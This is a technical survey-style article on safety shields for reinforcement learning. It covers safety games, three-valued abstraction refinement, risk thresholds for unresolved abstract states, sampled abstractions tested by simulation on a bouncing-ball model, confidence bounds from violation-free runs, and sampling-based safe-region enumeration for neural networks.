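# Estimated violation probabilities for abstract states that refinement leaves undecided

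## Shields, abstraction and the states that refinement leaves undecided

A shield is a component that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those it does not allow. Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions, which may be random or depend on the past) by trying actions and collecting rewards. Such a program may have to crash a few times before it learns to avoid crashing, and the method does not rule out later crashes. A shield enforces the safety requirement separately from the learning, during and after training.

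*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before learning starts, from a specification of what must never happen and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can come before the agent and list the allowed actions, or come after it and replace the unsafe ones. It must also interfere as little as possible. This is usually called permissiveness, meaning how many actions or policies a shield leaves unchanged.

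Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is still safe, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill it. The shield therefore has to block actions well before the violation they can lead to, and determining how long before requires solving a game.

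### The safety game

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain the game using the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells, some containing buildings. Wind from the southwest sometimes pushes the drone off course. They start with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and hits the building in 5B with probability 1 − p.

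Deleting the MDP's probabilities and keeping its list of possible outcomes turns it into a game. The controller picks an action, and the environment, now an opponent, chooses the successor state that is worst for the controller. The controller wins if play never reaches a bad state.

The solution runs backwards from the bad states:

- Start with the set of bad states.
- Add every state in which each available action leaves the environment some answer that lands in the set.
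- Repeat until a round adds nothing.

Cell 4A joins in the first round, because the wind can turn both north and east into a collision with 5B. Cells further from the building join in later rounds. Whatever remains at the end is the safe set W, the largest set of non-bad states with this property:

for every s in W there is an action a such that every answer of the environment to a leads back into W.

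The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. The shield then allows an action exactly when every possible response to it keeps the game in W. Each state in W has at least one such action, so the agent always has an allowed action and stays safe forever if the model is right.

Conventions differ on whether the environment or the controller moves first. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the environment moves first, and the controller observes that move before choosing its own. The order can change which states are safe, but it doesn't affect anything below.

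### Winning, losing and unknown

A linear-time algorithm can still be too slow when the graph is enormous. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) solves safety games for digital circuits, where each latch stores one bit, so n latches give 2ⁿ states. The problem is EXPTIME-complete in the length of the circuit description. The tool handled circuits with several tens of latches and a few hundred gates.

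The standard remedy is to group concrete states into abstract states, each of which the analysis treats as a single state. The water tank model already did this by dividing the level, a real number, into bands one litre wide.

Grouping creates an ambiguity. If an abstract state has three members and only two of them have an action that keeps play safe for the next step, the abstract state can be read as having such an action or as lacking one. The solution is to use both readings. Pre(Y) denotes the set of concrete states from which the controller has an action that keeps the next state in Y, whatever the environment does.

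- The reading that favours the environment keeps an abstract state only if all its members lie in Pre(Y). It is as if the environment could choose which member the play is really in.
- The reading that favours the controller keeps an abstract state if at least one member lies in Pre(Y), as if the controller could choose.

Each reading starts with the abstract states that could count as non-bad under it and removes states until the set stops changing. An abstract state is winning if it remains under the environment's reading, losing if it is removed even under the controller's reading, and unknown if it is removed under the environment's reading but remains under the controller's.

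Brenguier and colleagues prove that the true losing set lies between the two computed ones, so a verdict of winning or losing holds for every concrete state in the group. An unknown verdict doesn't show what proportion of the group is losing. The group may mix winning and losing states, but it may also be entirely winning, with the proof failing only because a neighbouring group is too coarse.

If the controller wins under the environment's reading, it also wins the real game. But as de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan point out in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, an ordinary conservative abstraction can prove wins for only one player. If the controller fails to win the abstract game, this doesn't show whether the real game is lost or the grouping is bad. The three-way split separates these cases. It is also used well beyond safety games. In *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through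 Three-valued Abstraction*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) use a third truth value, "undefined", for questions about what groups of agents can achieve, and prove that any defined answer carries over to the original model.

### One refinement step

Refinement splits abstract states to make the analysis more precise. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) uses failed attempts at control to choose which states to split. When its algorithm fails to control the abstract game, it obtains an abstract counterexample and checks whether this also works in the concrete game. If it does, the controller loses the concrete game. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious and guides the next split. A counterexample in a game has to be a whole strategy for the environment, because it must beat every reply the controller could make, whereas a single bad run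 can be enough in ordinary verification. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) addresses games that have a source of randomness as well as two adversaries.

Luca de Alfaro and Pritam Roy proposed a method that needs no counterexample. It splits an unknown abstract state on the border, which for a safety game is the border between unknown and losing states. *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Neis, 2008), a seminar handout on their method, presents a game with seven concrete states from the side of the player who wants to reach state 7. From the other player's side, it is a safety game in which state 7 is bad, the controller moves in states 2, 3 and 4, and the environment moves everywhere else.

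The analysis starts with four abstract states: {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7}. On the first pass {7} is losing, and so is {5, 6}, because the environment can get from there to 7. Both {1} and {2, 3, 4} are unknown.

In the group {2, 3, 4}, every move available to the controller from state 3 leads into the losing region, but states 2 and 4 each have a move that avoids it. So the algorithm splits the group into {3} and {2, 4}, and {3} is losing at once. On the next pass {1} becomes losing too, because the environment can move from 1 to 3. The remaining group {2, 4} is safe, so this one split decides all seven states.

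This example is unusually easy. In a large game, a split typically settles only a small part of one group and leaves the rest for another round. Neis reports that the method never needs a finer abstraction to prove a property than the counterexample-guided approach, which may need more refinement.

### Why refinement stops early

For a finite game, the loop always ends in principle. Each round of Brenguier and colleagues' algorithm makes one more latch visible, so in the worst case it ends up with the full circuit. The abstraction was meant to avoid working with the full circuit, so in practice the loop ends when time runs out or when the data structures that store the sets no longer fit in memory.

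How much refinement helps seems to depend heavily on the problem. On most of Brenguier and colleagues' benchmarks, the version of their tool without abstraction was the fastest, although refinement finished some examples that the plain version did not. They suspect that circuits written out gate by gate have lost the structure a good abstraction would exploit. Results were slightly better a year later. Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) report in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* that a solver built on de Alfaro and Roy's idea decided 10 more of 250 instances than the same solver without refinement. Still, 30 of the 250 were not solved by any single-threaded tool within the time limit, and 11 remained unsolved when the organisers let tools use four processor cores.

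Infinite games are harder because running the algorithm longer may not help. According to Neis, the algorithm terminates if there is a finite family of regions closed under the set operations and one-step predecessors it uses. Timed games have such a family, but many hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, do not. For hybrid systems, even whether a bad state is reachable is undecidable in general.

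States can also be left undecided because the loop stops once it has succeeded. The solver that Jacobs and colleagues describe halts as soon as it has classified the initial states, since the remaining ones no longer affect the answer. That is enough for someone who wants a single working controller. But a shield has to evaluate whatever action the agent proposes, and some of those actions may lead to states the solver never classified.

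An abstract state that the analysis has proved neither safe nor unsafe when refinement stops is an unresolved state.

### A number in place of a verdict

The cautious way to treat unresolved states is to count them as losing. Every guarantee survives, and the shield blocks every action that might lead into one, which could be most of the interesting ones if the unresolved region is large. Counting them as winning restores those actions and throws the proof away. The method at issue here sits in between. It gives the doubtful actions an estimated violation probability, meaning the probability of ever reaching a bad state, or of reaching one within a stated number of steps. The shield then applies this rule:

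- Allow action a in state s if the analysis has proved all its successors safe.
- Otherwise allow a if its estimated violation probability is at most ε.
- Otherwise block a and let a fallback policy, the safe or safest-known policy, take over.

The number ε is the risk threshold. Könighofer and colleagues describe a close relative of this rule, except that it uses probabilities for all states and has no separate class of proved ones. It rests on minimal risk: the violation probability from a state when the agent follows the safest possible policy from there on. Over a horizon of h steps, write x(s, h) for the minimal risk. It is 1 if s is bad and 0 if s is not bad and no steps remain. In all other cases

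x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the successors s′. An action is acceptable if its own sum is at most ε. They use a finite horizon because an event with a small chance at every step happens sooner or later with probability one, so over an infinite horizon the rule would be almost as strict as the game.

Their drone experiment shows why a positive threshold is appealing. The wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the horizon was 20 steps. With ε = 0, the shield forced a long detour around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. However, lower thresholds produced fewer crashes, as expected.

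An agent that has entered an unresolved state, however, is not assured of another safe action, as it would be in the game's safe set, and the fallback policy may be only the best of several bad options. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

The threshold also applies to one decision at a time. In another of their examples, the agent makes four moves. At each move it can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the shield allows B at the first move because the agent could choose A from then on. It allows B at the other three moves for the same reason. An agent that takes B all four times runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The shield could forbid B after its first use, but it would then have to keep track of risks the agent has already taken. This is an instance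 of a proven general conflict between safety and full permissiveness.

If the exact minimal risk cannot be computed, Könighofer and colleagues require an upper bound on it. An estimate is weaker than an upper bound. Anyone who uses an estimate in the rule must explain what it estimates, and there are at least three possible answers.

### What the number can express

The most familiar source of violation probability is randomness in the environment. For example, wind pushes the drone aside in 5% of cases, or a sensor fails once in ten thousand readings. If the model has these frequencies right, the resulting probability describes real randomness, which would remain even if the current state were known exactly.

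The number can also express an assumed distribution over the concrete states inside the abstract state. The analysis shows only that the drone is in one of these concrete states. Some are safe and others are not, so an average requires weights. Equal weights, the usual first choice, are an assumption that doesn't follow from the grouping, and they would change if someone described the same region with different variables.

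The last kind of uncertainty is sampling error. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a property by simulating runs, and it gives the estimate with a stated error and confidence. If 1% of the members of a group are doomed and an engineer tests 100 of them at random, the test finds no doomed member about 37% of the time. The engineer needs 299 draws without a failure to say, at 95% confidence, that the doomed share is below 1%. More draws reduce sampling error but not the other two kinds of uncertainty.

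A single figure such as "2%" can combine all of these, and people do not always say which ones it includes. The distinction matters because the remedies differ: a better model of the wind, better knowledge of where the agent enters the group, or more computing time.

An adversarial game contains none of these probabilities. Converting an MDP to a game removes them, and many games had none to begin with. The refinement loops of Henzinger and colleagues and of de Alfaro and Roy only classify states as winning, losing or unknown, so someone has to add the probabilities afterwards. Simulation also requires this step, because anyone who simulates must first decide where the runs start, how the environment moves and which policy the agent follows.

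The game's results also do not translate directly into probabilities. A winning state has minimal risk 0 in any MDP that the game covers, but a losing state can have a minimal risk below 1. Cell 4A is losing because the wind could blow the drone into the building. If the wind does so one time in twenty, the risk of flying north for one step is 5%. A shield that blocks every losing state but tolerates some risk in unresolved states may therefore block a losing state with a 1% risk and allow an unresolved one with a 4% risk.

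One can group an MDP's states without assuming any weights within a group. De Alfaro and Roy (2006), in *Magnifying-Lens Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, compute a lower and an upper bound for each region. This gives an interval instead of the desired single number, and the interval may be wide.

### One abstract state with 1,000 members

The assumed distribution is probably the easiest of the three to overlook, so this example isolates it. An unresolved abstract state contains 1,000 concrete states. Ten of them are doomed, meaning that a violation follows whatever the agent does. From each of the other 990, some policy keeps the agent safe forever. The environment is deterministic, and there is enough computing time to test every concrete state, so there is no sampling error.

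Write μ(c) for the probability that the agent enters the group at member c, and r(c) for the minimal risk from c, which here is 1 for the doomed members and 0 for the others. The violation probability on entering the group, with the safest possible play afterwards, is

Σ μ(c) · r(c).

With equal weights this is 10/1,000, or 1%. A shield with ε = 0.05 lets the agent in.

A policy that always enters the abstract state through one particular doomed member has a μ of 1 at that member and 0 elsewhere, so its risk is 1, a hundred times the estimate. A policy that enters through a doomed member one time in five has a risk of 20%, still four times the threshold. The 1% estimate is calculated correctly, but it gives the risk for a randomly chosen member, and the agent does not enter at random.

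I don't think we can assume that a learned policy will rarely reach these states just because they make up only ten in a thousand.

Maximizing reward often leads an agent close to the edge of what is safe. Without a shield, Könighofer and colleagues' drone learned the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings. Unresolved states tend to lie along the same edge, between the region proved safe and the losing region. If the shortcut runs through the ten doomed states, training can steer the policy towards them as long as the reward on the way outweighs the penalty for the violation.

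An engineer could replace the equal weights with entry frequencies from the agent's own runs. That gives the right answer for the policy that produced the runs, but it goes out of date as the policy changes, which happens constantly during training. Taking the worst member instead gives a sound bound that holds for every concrete state in the group, and so for every policy. Here the bound is 1, so the shield blocks the whole group, including the 990 harmless members. Splitting off the ten states where a violation is certain would give exact answers of 1 for them and 0 for the others, but the analysis did not reach that refinement step.

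## A bouncing ball: a sampled abstraction tested by simulation

The last example assumed enough computing time to test every concrete state in a group. When heights and speeds are real numbers, a group has infinitely many members, and it can be too hard even to compute exactly which groups lead to which. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) approximate these transitions by simulating a few members of each group. They then run the finished shield a million times to see whether it ever fails.

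This test produces a violation probability for the whole shielded system, not for a single abstract state. The shield contains no risk threshold. This case supplies the statistical part of the method: how to derive a bound on the risk from a series of simulations without violations, and what that bound covers.

### The ball and its grid

The ball's state is its height and velocity. The ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 metres up, falls, and loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit it. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. It sends a rising ball back down with extra speed and increases a slowly falling ball's speed to 4 m/s.

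The bad state is a dead ball, meaning one within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less. A run lasts 120 seconds, or 1,200 decisions. Each hit adds one penalty point and a dead ball adds 1,000, so a good player keeps the ball alive with few hits. Uppaal Stratego, which learns policies for models written in the verification tool Uppaal, found a policy that needs about 48 hits per run but was not safe, despite the penalty for a dead ball.

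To build a shield, Brorholt and colleagues cut the plane of heights and velocities into square cells, each of which is an abstract state. A cell width of 0.02 gives 900,000 cells, and a width of 0.01 gives 3.6 million. An action leads from cell C to cell C′ if at least one point in C can end up in C′ after 0.1 seconds.

The safe cells come from solving the safety game on this grid in the reading that favours the environment. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a safe strategy on the grid is also safe for the real ball. They do not compute the reading that favours the controller, so the shield treats losing and unresolved cells alike. The method also has no refinement loop, so someone has to choose a finer grid and start again if the result is too cautious.

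### Simulated transitions

The hard part is to find out which cells an action leads to. For the ball, an exact algorithm exists, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially. For systems whose equations contain sines and cosines, the problem is undecidable. Brorholt and colleagues use this substitute:

- Place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell. In k dimensions this makes nᵏ points, or 16 for the ball with n = 4.
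- For each action, simulate one period from every point.
- Record the cells where the simulations end, and treat all other cells as unreachable.

Bounces are random, so for the ball they simulate the most pessimistic one, which loses the most speed.

If the simulator is accurate, every transition that this procedure records is real, but it can miss some. For example, if an action triples the position, the members of a one-dimensional cell from 0 to 1 end up anywhere between 0 and 3, which covers three cells. With n = 2, the sample points are 0 and a number just below 1, which land in the bottom and top cells. The procedure never records the middle cell, although a third of the members go there. If the middle cell is losing, the game will class a dangerous action as safe. A third point at 0.5 would fix this example, but no value of n is enough for every system. Sudden jumps are especially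 awkward, and a bounce is one, because two neighbouring members can end up with opposite velocities if only one of them has touched the ground.

A missing transition takes a move away from the environment, so the error always favours the controller. A cell found unsafe in the sampled game would also be unsafe in the exact game on the same grid, but a cell found safe might not be, so the proof no longer applies to the shield. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists omitted transitions among four typical errors of inexperienced model-builders. Brorholt and colleagues knowingly omit transitions and state that their shield may be unsafe.

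They give two reasons to expect it to work anyway. More points make the recorded transitions more accurate, and a game played on whole cells often tolerates small errors. A missing transition does harm only if it leads to a dangerous cell while all the recorded ones look safe. Most missed cells probably lie next to recorded ones and have the same classification, safe or unsafe.

To measure accuracy, they drew 100 million random states, took a random action in each, and checked whether the step ended in a recorded cell. For cells of width 1 or less, n = 3 was enough for more than 99% of steps to end in a recorded cell. At exactly 99%, a run of 1,200 decisions would still contain about a dozen steps that did not.

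### Nineteen minutes or 41 hours

JuliaReach, a tool for computing reachable sets, errs in the opposite direction. From a given cell it computes a region that is certain to contain every successor, so it may add transitions that don't exist but never misses one. A shield built this way is safe by construction, as long as the model is right. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches on the ball:

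| Cell width | Method | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run in the test |
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run in the test |
| 0.01 | Sampling, n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run in the test |
| 0.01 | Sampling, n = 4 | 19 min | No unsafe run in the test |
| 0.01 | Sampling, n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run in the test |
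| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

JuliaReach divides each period of 0.1 seconds into smaller time steps. With the coarser step, the extra imprecision made the initial state come out unsafe, after more than a day of computing. On the grid of width 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists. The exact approach is slow here because of the number of queries. The fine grid has 3.6 million cells and two actions, so it needs 7.2 million queries, which take about 20 milliseconds each on average. The ball is also a favourable case for JuliaReach, because its motion between bounces is linear.

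The shields from the two methods largely agree, though JuliaReach's is slightly more cautious. Their agreement is probably better evidence for the sampled shield than any number of runs without a violation, because JuliaReach's shield has a proof. However, Brorholt and colleagues made this comparison only for the ball.

The failure with n = 2 on the coarser grid shows that missed transitions can do real harm. The extent of the harm is unclear because the published entry, "unsafe run found", gives no failure rate and would be the same whether a shield failed once in a million runs or once in ten.

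Another of their models is an industrial converter that turns 10 volts into 15 and must keep the output within half a volt of the target. On a grid of width 0.05, sampling with n = 2 gave a shield that passed the test with no violations, but with n = 3 and n = 4 the initial state came out unsafe. Every transition found with n = 3 is real, so the initial state would also be unsafe in the exact game on this grid, and the n = 2 shield existed only because sampling had missed some transitions.

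On finer grids the initial state came out safe for all three values of n, which suggests that the coarse grid was at fault, not the converter. If so, the coarse grid was too pessimistic, the sampling was too optimistic, and the two errors cancelled out. A test that only counts failures cannot distinguish such a shield from one with a sound basis.

### The tool and its hidden threshold

For the 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues worked out by hand how to sample each model's randomness. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the procedure in a tool built into Uppaal. The user supplies a safety property, a range for each variable and the number of cells. With 1.43 million cells and n = 3, the tool took 218 seconds on the bouncing ball.

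Detecting every source of randomness in an arbitrary Uppaal model proved difficult, so Coshy lets the simulator draw random outcomes and repeats each simulation m times. According to the 2025 paper, this may miss corner cases. For example, a two-dimensional cell with n = 3 and m = 20 gets 9 × 20 = 180 simulations per action. If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring in each simulation, the probability that all 180 miss it is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. For an outcome with a 0.1% chance, the probability is about 84%.

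In the sampled game, the environment can always choose the outcome if it turned up at least once in the samples, and can never choose it otherwise. The game therefore has a kind of risk threshold, around or below 1% per step, which nobody set deliberately and which varies by chance from one cell to the next.

Coshy also has to handle states outside its grid, which for the ball ends at a height of 11 metres and a speed of 13 m/s. A fast ball can leave the grid. The analysis never examined what happens outside it, so these states are unresolved, much like those a refinement loop leaves undecided. The user can make the tool stop with an error, count all outside states as safe, or count them all as unsafe.

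Coshy can also use sampling to classify the states outside the grid. It checks some of them and counts the whole outside as unsafe if any sampled state is unsafe. For the ball, one sampled state combined a stopped ball with a height of 22 and a velocity of 26, which may never occur in play. Coshy classified the outside as unsafe, and the resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Counting the outside as safe gives a more permissive shield. An estimated violation probability would be a natural alternative to Coshy's yes/no decision.

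In the 2023 experiments, agents that trained with the shield did better than agents that were given it only after training. In a car-following task, the agents that trained with it had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the others. An agent that trains without a shield may come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks.

### The bound after a million clean runs

To test a shield, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent act at random for one million episodes while the shield corrected it. If no violation occurred, they computed a 99% confidence interval for the probability that a run is safe.

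Write q for the probability that a single run ends in a violation. The runs are independent, so the probability that N of them are all clean is (1 − q)ᴺ. To get an upper bound on q at confidence 1 − α, find the value at which a clean result would have had only probability α:

(1 − q)ᴺ = α, so q = 1 − α^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/α)/N.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a million clean runs put the risk below about 4.6 in a million. With α = 0.05 and q = 1%, the same formula gives the 299 clean draws mentioned earlier. The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if many people repeated the whole test, at least 99% of them would get a bound that holds.

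This bound is one-sided. The Clopper–Pearson interval is two-sided and also works when there are failures. It contains every q for which the probability of seeing at most the observed number of failures and the probability of seeing at least that number are both α/2 or more. With no failures, its lower end is 0 and its upper end solves (1 − q)ᴺ = α/2, which gives about ln(2/α)/N, or 5.3/N at 99% confidence. This is slightly weaker than the one-sided bound because the interval also allows α/2 for an error at the lower end, which cannot occur here because no risk is below 0. A single failure in a million runs would have raised the upper end to 7.4 in a million.

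### The published intervals, recomputed

The 2023 paper reports an interval of 99.9995% to 100% for every model except the ball and the simple random walk. Either formula gives this interval for a million runs without a violation.

For the ball, the interval is 99.9999% to 100%, which means a risk of at most one in a million. That would take 4.6 million runs without a violation using the one-sided formula, or 5.3 million using Clopper–Pearson. The text mentions one million runs, which would support a lower bound of only 99.9995%. Either the ball had more runs than the text states or the last digit of the reported bound is wrong.

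The 2025 paper has a mismatch in the other direction. In the worked example, Brorholt and colleagues ran a trained agent under the shield 10,000 times without a violation, and Uppaal returned a risk between 0 and 0.00053. This agrees with Clopper–Pearson (5.3/10,000 = 0.00053) and means that at least 99.947% of runs are safe. The caption of the benchmark table, which is also based on 10,000 runs per model without a violation, gives 99.47%, apparently because a 9 was dropped. The error is conservative, since it makes the bound on the risk ten times as large as it should be.

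All these figures are risks per run, so their practical meaning depends on how long a run is. For the ball, 5.3 violations per million two-minute runs would mean one dead ball in about 260 days of continuous play. The bound from 10,000 runs corresponds to one every 63 hours.

The same figure, 99.9995% safe, looks much worse for the voltage converter. Brorholt and colleagues report its running costs per 120 microseconds. If the runs in the safety test were equally long, a million of them add up to two minutes of operation, and the bound allows a violation every 23 seconds.

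### When a confidence interval is sound

A method for computing 99% intervals is sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least 99% of the time, whatever that probability is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the statistical methods in current tools and found that many miss this standard. Some common methods reach the stated confidence only on average over all possible probabilities. They include the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals and the textbook Wald interval, which takes the observed frequency plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error.

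The Wald interval is particularly bad for testing shields. If no run fails, the observed failure rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval is the single point 0 whether there were ten runs or a million.

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson, which is sound for every probability. Uppaal uses it by default when the user fixes the number of runs in advance, so the intervals above come from a sound method. The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, is also sound, but with it a million clean runs would only put the risk below 0.16%, about 300 times the Clopper–Pearson bound.

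A confidence interval can fall short of its stated confidence when the user asks for a certain precision and the tool keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the estimate, so sampling tends to stop when the estimate happens to be off. Uppaal's default in this mode applies Clopper–Pearson after every run, which is not sound. Of the ten tools in the survey that offer such a mode, only two used a sound method, compared with five of the eight that offer a fixed number of runs. In experiments with expected rewards on 44 benchmark instances, a stopping rule of this kind produced "95%" intervals that, in the worst case, contained the true value only 72% of the time.

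Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found the same flaw in most methods that estimate an MDP's transition probabilities in rounds. These methods allow the full permitted error in every round, which is like repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Kueffner and colleagues replace the confidence intervals with confidence sequences, whose guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once. On average, their implementation needed a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best one.

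Shield designers face a similar problem if they raise n until a shield passes. If an engineer tests K candidate shields, each with error probability α, the probability that at least one passes even though its risk exceeds the bound can be as high as Kα, or 10% for ten candidates at 99% confidence. Testing each candidate with error probability α/K keeps this probability to at most α and raises the bound only slightly. The two-sided bound changes from ln(2/α)/N to ln(2K/α)/N, so for ten candidates and a million runs each it rises from 5.3 to 7.6 in a million.

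### One policy and every policy

Even a sound interval applies only to the conditions that were simulated. After a million runs without a violation, we can say roughly that, at 99% confidence, at most 5.3 runs in a million end in a violation when this random agent starts from this distribution of heights in this simulator.

By the definition in the 2025 paper, a shield is a strategy whose outcomes are all safe, whichever allowed actions the agent picks, so safety must hold for any policy the shielded agent follows.

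Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which has no choices left in it, so one can simulate whole runs and count violations, as Kueffner and colleagues point out. The risk under the worst policy is a maximum over all policies, so runs from one policy cannot give an upper bound on it. Uppaal makes it easy to move between these two questions without noticing. *UPPAAi* (2026), a paper on using the tool with language models, describes four interpretations of the same Uppaal model, which differ in how they resolve open choices. Building the shield treats the environment's choices as hostile moves in a game, whereas the test draws them at random.

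A random agent can easily miss a flaw in a shield. Suppose the ball stops bouncing only after one sequence of 40 choices (four seconds of play), and the shield allows both actions throughout. The random agent makes these choices with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. A million runs contain 1.2 billion decisions at which the sequence could begin, so the expected number of occurrences in the whole test is about 0.001. If the sequence saves a few hits, a learning agent may discover it and use it in every run.

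Brorholt and colleagues deliberately chose a random agent because, they argue, a trained agent may have learned to act safely most of the time and so would challenge the shield less. This is a good reason not to rely on an agent that has been punished for violations, but random play is also biased in the ball example.

Every effective hit adds energy to the ball, and low energy is dangerous. In the 2025 demonstration, an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions hit the ball more often than necessary. The trained agent needed about 35 hits in 1,200 decisions. It saves hits by letting the ball lose energy, which brings the ball close to the states where the shield has to intervene. The random agent probably spends much less time near those states, so the trained agent may well be the harder test in this model.

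The 10,000 clean runs in the worked example used the trained agent, so they fill part of this gap, though with a hundredth as many runs. Testing both agents is better than testing either alone. An agent rewarded for killing the ball would be better still, because it would actively look for holes. Even if it found none, the result would cover only the policies it had tried.

The start distribution and the simulator also limit the result. The shield covers a ball dropped from five metres, but no test run starts there. The same simulator was used to build the shield and to test it. If real bounces sometimes lose 20% of the ball's speed, both the game and the test leave those bounces out, and even a million runs without a violation will not reveal the omission.

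### Random points and better coordinates

*Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (Devonport, Saoud and Arcak, 2021) draws a cell's sample points at random, which allows a statistical guarantee that evenly spaced points cannot give. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction μ of the cell's members have a successor that the abstraction leaves out. It requires at least (1/μ) · ln(c/δ) points, where c is the number of candidate successor sets.

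On the ball's fine grid this would be slow but feasible. For 99% confidence across all 7.2 million pairs of cell and action at once, each pair may have an error probability of only 0.01/7,200,000. With μ = 1%, that takes at least 2,000 points per pair, compared with 16 for n = 4. Judging by how the published running times grow with the number of points, building the shield would take more than five hours instead of 19 minutes, which is still far less than 41 hours.

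The result would not be a proof, though. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that an abstraction built from sampled data may be wrong on a small part of the state space, which shrinks with more computation. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024), in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, sample whole trajectories and obtain guarantees of this type for arbitrarily long horizons. The size of the remaining part is measured over randomly drawn members, but an agent can head for exactly the members in that part, as with the ten doomed states.

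Random outcomes limit sampling further because, as Kueffner and colleagues note, no finite sample can rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability. Guarantees over an unlimited horizon require knowing which transitions exist, or at least a lower bound on their probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield with an explicit risk threshold and estimates the transition probabilities while the agent learns, but it assumes a known list of possible transitions. For the ball, sampling may get that list wrong.

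For some systems, a better choice of variables makes most of the cells unnecessary. A ball in free fall keeps its total energy, so a grid over energy and velocity fits its motion much better than one over height and velocity. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) used these coordinates in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* to reduce the grid from 520,000 cells to 650, and built the shield in 1.3 seconds. If the grid uses energy and height instead, every cell comes out unsafe, because energy depends on the square of the velocity and so doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling.

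They still used sampling to build this shield, but with so few cells it may no longer be necessary. Two actions in each of 650 cells make 1,300 queries. Each query would be harder for an exact tool than before, because the cells are larger and become curved when translated back into heights and velocities. But the tool could take almost two minutes per query and still finish within the 41 hours that JuliaReach needed for the original grid.

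## Neural-network input regions: a sampled verdict on what share of a region is safe

Brorholt and colleagues sampled points in a cell to find where the ball could go next, then solved a game to decide which cells were safe. If checking a single point is quick, we can also assess a region directly by sampling it. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) does this for neural networks and bounds the unsafe share of each region's volume.

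A network that steers a robot takes in a list of numbers, such as distances to obstacles, and outputs an action. A safety property consists of a box of inputs, meaning a range for each number, and an action to avoid there. For example, the robot should not drive forward if an obstacle is straight ahead. "Safe" therefore describes one decision by one fixed network. A safe decision can still lead to a crash ten steps later, so the unsafe share of a box is not yet a violation probability. The method supplies a refinement loop and a number for each box, but no shield.

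Ordinary verification tools search a box for a single violation and answer yes or no. If two networks both fail, one may have a single tiny flaw and the other may be wrong almost everywhere. Marzari and colleagues want a list of all the safe parts of the box, and their tool for this is ε-ProVe. (Its ε is the side length of the smallest box it considers, not a risk threshold.)

### Splitting until the sample agrees

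The tool first rewrites the property as a single output that is zero or more when the decision is safe and negative when it is not. It then handles each box as follows:

- Draw n inputs uniformly at random from the box and run the network on them.
- If all n outputs are safe, list the box as safe.
- If all n outputs are violations, list the box as unsafe.
- Otherwise split the box in two along one input and repeat with each half.

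The loop ends when every box has a verdict or the undecided boxes have reached the minimum size. The tool leaves the undecided boxes off the safe list.

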